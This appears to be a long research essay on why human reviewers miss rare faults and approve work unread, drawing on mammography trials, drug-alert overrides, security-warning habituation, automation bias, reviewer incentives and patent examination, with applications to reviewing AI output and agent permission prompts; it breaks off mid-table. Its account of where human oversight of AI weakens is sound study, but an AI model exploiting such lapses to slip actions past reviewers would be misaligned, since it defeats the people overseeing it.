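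This makes it harder to predict what happens in approval work, where reviewers seldom learn promptly that they approved something faulty. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem for these reviewers. A reviewer who sees few serious faults might start objecting to trivial ones, which would keep up the number of comments without improving quality much. But reviewers do get informal feedback. If nothing breaks after a hundred approvals, they will reasonably conclude that most of the work is sound.

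The criterion is one of two thresholds in the leading model of the effect. The other determines how long a person searches before giving up. When targets are rare, people say "absent" sooner, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer of the objects in each image. A lower criterion can't help them recognize a knife they never looked at. Ending a search early saves time on nearly every item and seldom has visible bad consequences, so little discourages it.

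People sometimes miss a target because they respond too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key, and in one experiment searchers who could correct their last response caught their own mistakes. Evidence conflicts on whether making people slow down helps. Enforced delays reduced the criterion shift in some work that Caruso and colleagues cite, but slower responses did not improve detection when Wolfe and colleagues tested seven possible remedies.

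### The breast-screening trial

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, normally working through a batch in the same order. If detection falls within half an hour, both would be at their worst for the same women. A simple way to limit the damage would be for one of them to read the batch in reverse, so that at least one reader is fresh for every woman.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial at 46 screening centers, with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016). Software randomly assigned each batch, typically of about 35 women, to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women,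 or 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, which makes a benefit of that size unlikely.

The reason appears to be that there was no decline to correct. A reader was about as likely to detect cancer in the 40th woman as in the first. But the share of women whom a reader wanted to call back for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over those 40 cases. The trial had two flaws. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group didn't have their images read as planned, and at most centers the second reader could see the first reader's decision. But the result was the same at the 16 centers that hid that decision.

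A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which might be too short for a decline to show. The 2024 analysis joined up batches that a reader had worked through without a break of at least 20 minutes. It also counted cancers diagnosed up to three years later. Over as many as 200 women, the share of cancers that readers caught stayed level. The share of women they called back fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers became stricter about whom to call back. At the start of a session, readers were calling back women with the faintest signs of cancer, so they could later drop many of those recalls without missing many cancers.

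Screening data from Norway, covering about 610,000 women, show a similar pattern. Over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 19%, while detected cancers fell by only 5%. How many more faults a reader misses under a stricter criterion therefore depends on how strict the reader was at the start. A code reviewer who objects to every doubtful line could object much less often without letting many faults through, but one who already objects only to obvious faults could not.

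These results are evidence against applying Mackworth's 30-minute limit to every task that requires attention. They are not evidence against the low-prevalence effect, because cancer was equally rare in both groups throughout. Readers might have caught a larger share of cancers in a batch where half of the women had cancer, but the trial had no such batch. The results also don't rule out an effect of tiredness over a long shift. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 2.9 million examinations in which longer shifts and higher volumes were associated with more major discrepancies. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance showed little sign of declining over time at low or medium workloads, but did decline when the workload was high.

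### Reading a document is not watching a display

The double jump of the pointer in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment, so an observer who looked away missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The same is true of a contract or a pull request. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline over a watch when the signals persist. Reviewers can also reread a paragraph or take a break, which Mackworth's observers couldn't do. The vigilance decrement is therefore a poor model for someone working through a queue of documents, but a better one for someone who watches an AI agent's commands scroll past and has to stop a bad one in time.

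Reading has difficulties of its own. A radiologist knows roughly what an abnormality looks like, but a fault in code may look exactly like correct code, or may be something absent, such as a permission check that nobody wrote. The reviewer has to remember what the code should do and compare that with what it does. Similar comparisons from memory were associated with falling sensitivity in the tone experiment, though a reviewer who opens ten pull requests a day is nowhere near 30 events a minute. A document, unlike a picture, also has a clear end, and a reader can reach the last line without having taken in much and still feel finished.

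The low-prevalence effect seems more likely to carry over, because it depends on what people expect and not on the target disappearing. The evidence is still indirect, since the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and letters, but no contracts or code. The closest comparison may be a face-matching experiment they discuss, in which rare mismatches produced the effect only when people received feedback. Reviewers who expect sound work probably read less closely than those who expect trouble, but how much this lowers their catch rate is unknown.

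### Better work makes the remaining faults harder to catch

If the effect carries over, improving the work before it reaches the reviewer makes the review less effective. The table shows a reviewer with a d′ of 3 who handles 10,000 items at different levels of prevalence, always using the threshold that gives the fewest total errors.

| Faulty items | Catch rate | Faults caught | Faults missed | Sound items stopped |
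|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 4,666 | 334 | 334 |
| 10% | 78% | 779 | 221 | 115 |
| 2% | 58% | 116 | 84 | 25 |
| 0.2% | 28% | 6 | 14 | 2 |

Better work is still worth having because fewer faults get through at every step, but the gain is smaller than the drop in prevalence suggests. When prevalence falls from 2% to 0.2%, ten times fewer faults reach the reviewer, but only about six times fewer get past. An organization that measured a catch rate of 58% at the higher prevalence and assumed it would last would expect to miss 8 faults in 10,000 items, when it would actually miss 14. The reviewer also gets very little practice. At 20 items a day, 10,000 items take about two working years, during which the reviewer catches six faults.

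Even when faults are rare overall, some kinds can be far rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The items also differed in appearance, and players risk nothing by missing one, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, a code reviewer who regularly sees style errors but meets a deliberate backdoor once in a career could miss the backdoor in the same way.

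The table is optimistic because it treats the remaining faults as being as easy to recognize as the ones that disappeared. Automated tests and better AI models probably remove the obvious faults first. If the reviewer's d′ for the remaining faults is 2 instead of 3, a reviewer using the threshold that minimizes errors at 0.2% prevalence stops fewer than 2% of the faulty items, so approving everything would produce almost as few errors. A reviewer who treats a miss as 499 times worse than a needless stop would catch about 17 of the 20 faults, but would also stop nearly 1,600 sound items.

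## Why people stop reading repeated warnings

An organization can have software look for rare faults and raise an alert, rather than rely on a person to find them. For example, when a doctor orders two drugs that interact dangerously, the prescribing system can show her a warning before the order goes through. The warning gives her a reason to review her own order.

People can approve an action just by dismissing the alert about it. If a doctor clicks away a drug warning, the patient gets the drug, whereas a pull request that a code reviewer ignores stays in the queue. Alerts also interrupt people who are busy with another task and want to get back to it. People respond less and less to a warning they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation, and so they end up approving whatever it was about. A permission prompt from an AI agent is similar because one quick click lets the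 action go ahead.

### How often doctors override drug alerts

Doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers. Van der Sijs had run the introduction of a prescribing system at a hospital in Rotterdam, where doctors complained about useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them unread. Her thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), reprints the review with the figures behind that range. At one hospital, the software raised alerts on 20% of 87,789 orders, and doctors overrode 93% of the less serious warnings about drug interactions but only 27% of the most serious warnings about overdoses. In another study, override rates rose from about 50% to 75% over five years.

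Newer reviews don't suggest that much has changed. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an average override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) that has not been peer reviewed, put the rate at 80%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. Only five of its 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

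Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue, in which people who receive many warnings respond to them less and less. But an override counts the same whether the doctor read the warning and disagreed or never read it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to measure alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. They recommend measuring how often people respond appropriately to alerts, then looking for a significant and lasting drop. They also suggest that fatigue is a more likely explanation when people override every type of alert at a similar rate. By that standard, the doctors who overrode 93% of one type and 27% of another were still telling alerts apart.

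### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Suppose that 2 in every 100 alerts matter, a positive predictive value of 2%. A doctor who reads 100 alerts is interrupted unnecessarily 98 times. At 20 seconds per alert, she spends about 33 minutes reading them, or about 17 minutes for each one that matters.

Even fairly accurate software can produce mostly false alerts when few prescriptions are dangerous. Suppose 20 of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It produces 18 useful alerts and 998 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are useful. It would flag about 10% of prescriptions, close to the 13% average in the 2024 review. If it flagged only 1% of the safe prescriptions and still caught 18 dangerous ones, about 15% of its alerts would be useful. In practice, software that flags fewer safe prescriptions will usually miss more dangerous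 ones.

An alert that matters is clearly worth 17 minutes if it prevents a death, but probably not if it prevents a mild stomach ache. Neither alert helps a doctor who already knows about the interaction and plans to monitor the patient. But if the two alerts look alike, she can't tell which one she has without doing the reading she wanted to avoid.

Experts who examine overrides afterwards often agree with the doctor. In one study that van der Sijs reviewed, they agreed with 95.6% of decisions to override a valid alert. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and 84% of those overrides appear appropriate because the warnings are minor.

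The share was lower in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covered primary-care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate. The appropriate share may well be higher among all prescribers, since the sample included only heavy overriders. Some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, too wide a range for an average to mean much.

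A high share of appropriate overrides also doesn't show that anyone read the alerts. The table uses the same 100 alerts, on the assumption that a doctor who reads one can tell whether it matters.

| Doctor | Time spent | Overrides | Appropriate overrides | Important alerts heeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every alert | 33 minutes | 98 | 100% | 2 of 2 |
| Reads every second alert | 17 minutes | 99 | 99% | 1 of 2 |
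| Reads none | Almost none | 100 | 98% | 0 of 2 |

Experts would approve of 98% of a doctor's overrides even if the doctor read none of the warnings. Like the approval rate in a review queue, this percentage is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone is reading.

### Overload or desensitization

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. The first is overload, in which a clinician with complicated patients and many uninformative alerts can't easily pick out the useful ones. The second is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as the clinician sees it repeatedly. Overload would call for fewer useless alerts or simpler work, while desensitization would call for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

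Researchers analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians at health centers in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. At 20 seconds each, reading them all would take about 28 hours a year. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

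For each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, the share they accepted was 30% lower, for example 14% instead of 20%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were getting used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the reminder about flu shots for patients over 65 followed that pattern, probably because more patients had already had the shot elsewhere by later in the season.

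The data therefore support overload as an explanation, but mainly the part about uninformative alerts, since workload alone had no effect. The evidence that repetition causes clinicians to ignore reminders is weaker. An ignored reminder will probably appear again at the patient's next visit, so ignoring reminders may also cause repetition. Ancker and colleagues also couldn't judge which of more than a million alerts were useful, so they used repetition as a rough sign that an alert was not.

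Clinicians may ignore repeated alerts without being tired of them. A doctor who has already considered a drug combination learns little from a second warning, unless the patient's condition has changed. When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of its later appearances for the same patient. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* similarly found that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before (odds ratio 0.03).

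Six reminders are also too few to rule out desensitization. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts asking them to refer patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. By contrast, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports no steady decline for alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Doctors accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024. There were only 2,361 in those five years, though, so most doctors probably saw too few to get used to them.

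### Browser warnings and brain scans

Computer users evidently heed some security warnings, despite their reputation for clicking through all of them, and how many they heed depends on the type of warning and the browser. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* examined records of more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. When the warning was that a connection might not be secure, they continued past a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt still advised designers to limit the number of warnings users see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

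*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed how the same people responded to repeated warnings over days and weeks, which these records don't show. In the first experiment, 15 people looked at security warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed between showings, with a red background, an added symbol, or an animation that made the warning jiggle or grow.

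Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as people saw the warnings repeatedly, and their eyes rested on fewer points, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight. Attention declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

People in a scanner make no decisions that affect them, and people don't normally see 260 images of software in half an hour. So the researchers also ran a field experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, the students chose three apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. They were told to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos, and were quizzed on the list. The students saw about five permission warnings a day. The share of forbidden apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%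 among students whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Low predictive value can't easily explain this decline, because 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. But nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have learned that the warnings were harmless. Their incentives were also weaker than those in a hospital, although the researchers had told them they might lose course credit.

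Changing the warnings' appearance cut the loss from 32 percentage points to 11. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues had already found an advantage for changing warnings among 25 people in a scanner and another 80 at their own computers, whose mouse movements served as a measure of attention. It is less clear how long the advantage lasts beyond three weeks. The students saw changing warnings from the start, so the field experiment doesn't show whether a new look would win back people who had already stopped reading.

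Once people have stopped reading a warning, its content hardly matters. Vance and colleagues describe an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its text was changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately, so for the rest, approval had become little more than a formality.

People can also get used to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. This may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced the effect. Such carryover may help explain why Ancker and colleagues found no early peak for new reminders. The clinicians they studied had already seen thousands of similar reminders, so they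 may have been used to the new ones from the start.

### What fewer alerts achieved

The clearest success comes from a trial in nine intensive care units, which limited alerts to drug combinations that are high-risk for such patients. The units switched to the new alerts at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare units that had switched with those that hadn't. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports a modest 12% fall in the number of high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, a measure based on the drugs patients received rather than what doctors clicked. Doctors also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

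Changes in override rates are harder to interpret. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could fall that much without anyone paying more attention. Suppose pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always override. If they treat the rest as before, they override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. The removal still saves them 500 interruptions.

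Cutting alerts has sometimes changed little. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 81% of the doctors surveyed felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts, and 55% admitted to dismissing them unread. The researchers removed two types, about 13,000 alerts a month, and found no significant change in prescribing. This suggests that the removed alerts did little good and that removing them didn't make the others noticeably more effective. The 2024 review likewise found that override rates stayed high after hospitals had substantially reduced the number of alerts. If a hospital cuts the share of false alerts from 98% to 90%, most of the remaining alerts are still false.

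It can also be hard to agree on which alerts to remove. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked doctors and pharmacists which of the most frequently overridden interaction alerts their hospital could safely switch off. Switching them off for everyone was a problem because doctors' knowledge of the drugs varied, as did how routinely departments monitored patients. A cardiologist may not need a warning that a surgeon does. Van der Sijs also tried labelling alerts by seriousness, which left doctors better informed but made them override more.

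Some alerts go to the wrong person or appear at the wrong time, and fixing them doesn't require deciding which risks are acceptable. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that was meant for staff admitting patients to a hospital but also appeared when an outpatient provider opened the record. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), junior doctors said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

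Hospitals can instead make some alerts harder to dismiss than others. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts made up 3% of the total and intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged. Warnings intercepted 54.2%. Reminders made up 42% of the total, and doctors disregarded 99% of them. The mandatory alerts presumably worked because doctors couldn't click past them, so their success is weak evidence that doctors read them carefully.

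## Why approving is often the reviewer's easiest choice

Most reviewers can avoid reading an item by approving it, unlike a doctor facing a mandatory alert. An engineer who is rested, knows the system well and has a free hour may still approve a pull request unread, because reading it would take up her time and mostly benefit other people.

### What looking is worth, and to whom

Looking closely at an item pays for the reviewer only if

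p × q × B > k

Here p is the chance that the item is faulty, q is how much the chance of catching the fault rises if the reviewer looks, B is the number of minutes she personally saves by catching it, and k is the number of minutes looking takes her.

Suppose 2% of requests are faulty and a proper review would catch 80% of the faults. If a fault gets through, the engineer spends an hour on repairs and awkward conversations, so B is 60 minutes. A proper review therefore saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 60, or about 1 minute. The organization loses much more from the same fault, say the equivalent of 2,000 minutes, so the review saves it an average of 32 minutes. If the review takes 20 minutes, the organization is 12 minutes better off and the engineer is about 19 minutes worse off.

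A reviewer needs more than a minute just to set up, so she does better not to look at all than to compromise by looking for one minute.

Many people review properly out of pride or conscience, and the rule can count those motives as part of B. But B would have to reach 1,250 minutes, or about 21 hours, to justify a 20-minute review.

An organization could try to raise B by paying reviewers for correct decisions. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why this gets expensive as the work improves. In their model, a person receives an AI system's answer, which is wrong with probability p, and chooses how much effort e to put into checking it. Effort costs the person c(e) and catches a wrong answer with probability q(e). If the person earns R for each correct answer, the best level of effort satisfies

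R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the extra pay from slightly more effort, and the right side is the added burden of that effort. If the AI system makes a tenth as many errors, R has to be ten times larger to produce the same effort. The organization also pays R for all the answers that were correct without any checking, so its total cost rises about tenfold too. Yin and colleagues prove that even with more elaborate payments based on accuracy, including ones that use random spot checks, the necessary pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer, though perhaps more slowly.

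The proof assumes that pay can't be negative. A large fine for each missed fault would give the reviewer the same incentive, and the organization would rarely have to collect it. But if 0.2% of items were faulty, the fine would have to be worth about five weeks of the engineer's working time to make a 20-minute review worthwhile, and few people would take a job on those terms.

### Formal and real authority

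Even an owner who bears the whole loss from a bad decision may approve work without reading it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who lacks the time to learn about a proposal keeps formal authority but loses real authority to the subordinate who made it.

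In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) choose one of several projects, or none. At first, neither knows which projects are good. Each can work to find out, and the agent succeeds with probability e and the principal with probability E. The principal's favorite project is worth V to her. The agent's favorite is worth αV to her on average, where α, which is at most 1, measures how well their interests agree.

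An informed principal picks her own favorite. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favorite and she approves it, because she would probably do worse by choosing for herself. Her expected payoff is

E × V + (1 − E) × e × αV − the cost of her effort

The agent has real authority when he is informed and the principal is not. This happens with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the agent is. When attention is harder for the principal to spare, she investigates less and approves more on the agent's word. But he also has more reason to investigate, because she is less likely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole call this effect initiative, and it can leave the principal better off.

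In the table's example, each person's favorite project is worth 1 to them. Effort e lowers the agent's payoff by e²/2, and effort E lowers the principal's by 0.6E² when attention is easy for her and by 1.2E² when it is hard.

| Agreement of interests (α) | Principal's attention | Principal informed | Agent informed | Approved on the agent's word | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Cheap | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.55 |
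| 0.8 | Expensive | 12.5% | 87.5% | 77% | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | Cheap | 80% | 20% | 4% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | Expensive | 36% | 64% | 40% | 0.29 |

The busier principal approves three times as often on the agent's word. She still gains when their interests mostly agree, because the agent is informed much more often, but she loses when their interests mostly differ. In a version of the model with many subordinates, Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is always best for the firm, because it convinces subordinates that the boss won't interfere, which a promise alone wouldn't do.

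These benefits depend on assumptions that often fail in review. In the basic model, the agent's favorite project never harms the principal, but a faulty pull request can do harm. The agent also works harder only because he cares which project the principal chooses. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong and closer monitoring improves behavior. Searching for security holes is more like the embezzlement case, while choosing between two reasonable designs is more like their model. The model also gives no reason to think that an AI agent works harder when its user stops paying attention.

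*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarizes work by Athey and colleagues showing that people have less reason to gather useful information if an AI system usually makes the decision. So even though the system predicts better than people do, an organization may be better off leaving the decision to them, or even investing less in the system's reliability.

Urgency also shifts real authority to the agent. When a project loses value while the principal investigates, she investigates only briefly, or approves without checking if she trusts the agent enough. This shift is hard for outsiders to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a principal overrules her agents, but warn that agents may not propose things they expect her to refuse.

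### Refusing costs more than accepting

Refusing a request usually takes time, which the rule for when to look ignores. The engineer can approve a request with one click. To refuse it, she has to explain what is wrong, perhaps argue with the author, and later review a new version. If each refusal takes her 30 minutes, catching a fault saves her only 30 minutes instead of 60, and looking is worth about half a minute. If she also stops 1% of sound items by mistake, that value falls to about 11 seconds. If a refusal takes more than an hour, she loses less time by missing the fault than by catching it.

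Official procedures can make it easier to approve a decision than to change it. Polish clerks, for example, had to give reasons for changing a computer's classification of an unemployed person, but not for accepting it. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes the same imbalance in AI writing assistants, which typically list many suggestions and then ask whether to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while accepting only some takes a judgment and an action for each.

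Tao and colleagues tested what happens when accepting and rejecting both require an explanation. Students in a university data science course wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. Four were deliberately flawed. One relied on invented references, and another recommended irrelevant data. The researchers randomly assigned students either to accept or reject each suggestion without explanation or to justify every decision in writing. In this comparison of 129 students, those who had to justify their decisions accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, compared with 65% and 81% among those who didn't.

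The requirement therefore made students better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, as well as more reluctant to accept them. By a rough calculation from these averages, their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. But many of the justifications were superficial, and half of the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than most reviewers encounter. This was also a single class exercise, so it's unclear whether people would keep thinking about their justifications after writing hundreds of them.

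Requiring a second signature can make each person's review less worthwhile. If a colleague will catch 80% of the faults anyway, the engineer's own review raises the chance of catching a fault by only 16 percentage points. Her review is then worth about 12 seconds of her time, or 6 if they would share the blame for a miss. Her colleague may reason the same way, in which case neither looks. Aghion and Tirole find similar free riding when several principals share a project's profits. But they also find that when a brief look takes little effort and a thorough one takes a great deal, several people who each look briefly can learn more than one person working alone.

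### When the machine answers first

People who review AI output usually see the system's answer before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues note that this makes them more likely to agree with it, an effect called anchoring. Anchoring contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required pressing a button. Some students had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The aid also gave six wrong recommendations, and students followed an average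 of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told them that the aid was not always right but the gauges and map were.

Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, both by missing events and by following bad recommendations.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. Having a partner didn't significantly affect either kind of error, perhaps because the partner also had arithmetic problems to solve. Neither an instruction to verify every recommendation nor the word "Verify" on the screen helped significantly. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong recommendations (2.59 of six, versus 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

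These students had little to lose by making mistakes, so their results may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. Studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker automation bias or none, which suggests incentives matter. But experts also know more about the task, so the comparison can't separate motivation from skill.

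Experts can also be swayed by wrong advice, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and fixed a mistake after correct advice in 29. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include assessments where the AI system was right. Time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice misled the experts, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

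Evidence that looks convincing can make wrong advice harder to resist. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of medical questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with help from a language model. When physicians judged that a citation supported the model's advice, they adopted 77% of correct recommendations, compared with 34% otherwise. But they resisted only 35% of incorrect recommendations, compared with 92% otherwise. Some may have rated a source more favorably because they already found the answer convincing.

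### What accountability changes

If reviewers approve work without reading it because missing a problem has few consequences for them, making them answer for their decisions should help. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found less automation bias among people who felt accountable, in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that students and pilots who felt accountable also checked the automation more.

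But an organization can't simply tell people to feel accountable. In an experiment with professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more, but that may be because conscientious people tend to do both. The experiment also may not have added much accountability, since pilots already answer for their flights every working day.

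A small experiment was more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but the difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers about work they are responsible for, and halt that work if the researchers can't explain it. The paper cites the 1996 finding by Mosier and colleagues as a reason to expect that the prospect of an audit would make staff try harder to understand their work. That finding is about how accountable people feel, so it only weakly supports the prediction. But the incentive has an advantage over blame for missed faults,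 because it wouldn't shrink as faults became rarer. A researcher could fail an audit even if the work had no faults.

### When less scrutiny is right

Reviewers can also be right to look less closely at a reliable source. In the engineer's case, a 20-minute review is worthwhile for the organization only if more than 1.25% of requests are faulty, and for her only if more than about 42% are. Between those rates, approving requests unread saves her time but leaves the organization worse off. Below 1.25%, skipping the review is better for the organization too, unless the faults are unusually harmful.

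The engineer's trust is justified only if she has good evidence that faults are rare. If her reviews catch 80% of faults, she would need to review about 300 requests without finding a fault to be 95% confident that fewer than 1.25% are faulty. At 20 minutes each, that would take 100 hours. If she stops reading after 30 good requests, she is mostly guessing. From then on, she learns only about the faults that somebody else notices.

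Trust earned by a good record should also change with the evidence. A reviewer who has been skimming routine work should slow down when the AI model changes or the work moves into an unfamiliar area. An organization can check whether reviewers adjust in this way by comparing how closely they review each kind of work with how many faults a careful second reviewer finds in a random sample of it. If they skim everything equally despite different fault rates, that suggests neglect.

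In Skitka's first experiment, students estimated that the aid's recommendations were wrong about 18% of the time, when the true figure was 6%. They underrated the aid, so too much trust can't explain why they followed most of its wrong recommendations when they could have checked the gauges or the map. More likely, they didn't check because it meant looking away from the joystick task and they had little to gain.

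## Official sign-off in courts, patent offices, insurers and banks

An official's signature can give a company a patent, let police enter a home or help a bank repossess a house. Like the engineer with ten pull requests, the officials who sign usually need more time to refuse than to approve. But a quick approval doesn't prove that an official was overloaded, because the application may have been good or the organization may never have meant anyone to read it. Two studies come closest to isolating the effect of workload, because in both the workload changed for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the items under review.

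### Patent examiners with less time

A US patent examiner reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), and decides whether the invention deserves a patent. The law favors approval, because the examiner must grant the patent unless she sets out a reason not to. Refusing an invention as obvious takes the most work, since she has to piece together several earlier sources and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, including any arguments with the applicant.

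The Patent Office sets the hours allowed for each application based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15%, so an examiner who rises from GS-7 to GS-14 has about half the time for the same application. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to test whether examiners grant more patents when they have less time. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, covering about 9,000 examiners and nearly 1.2 million applications.

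| Pay grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Rise after accounting for years of experience (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
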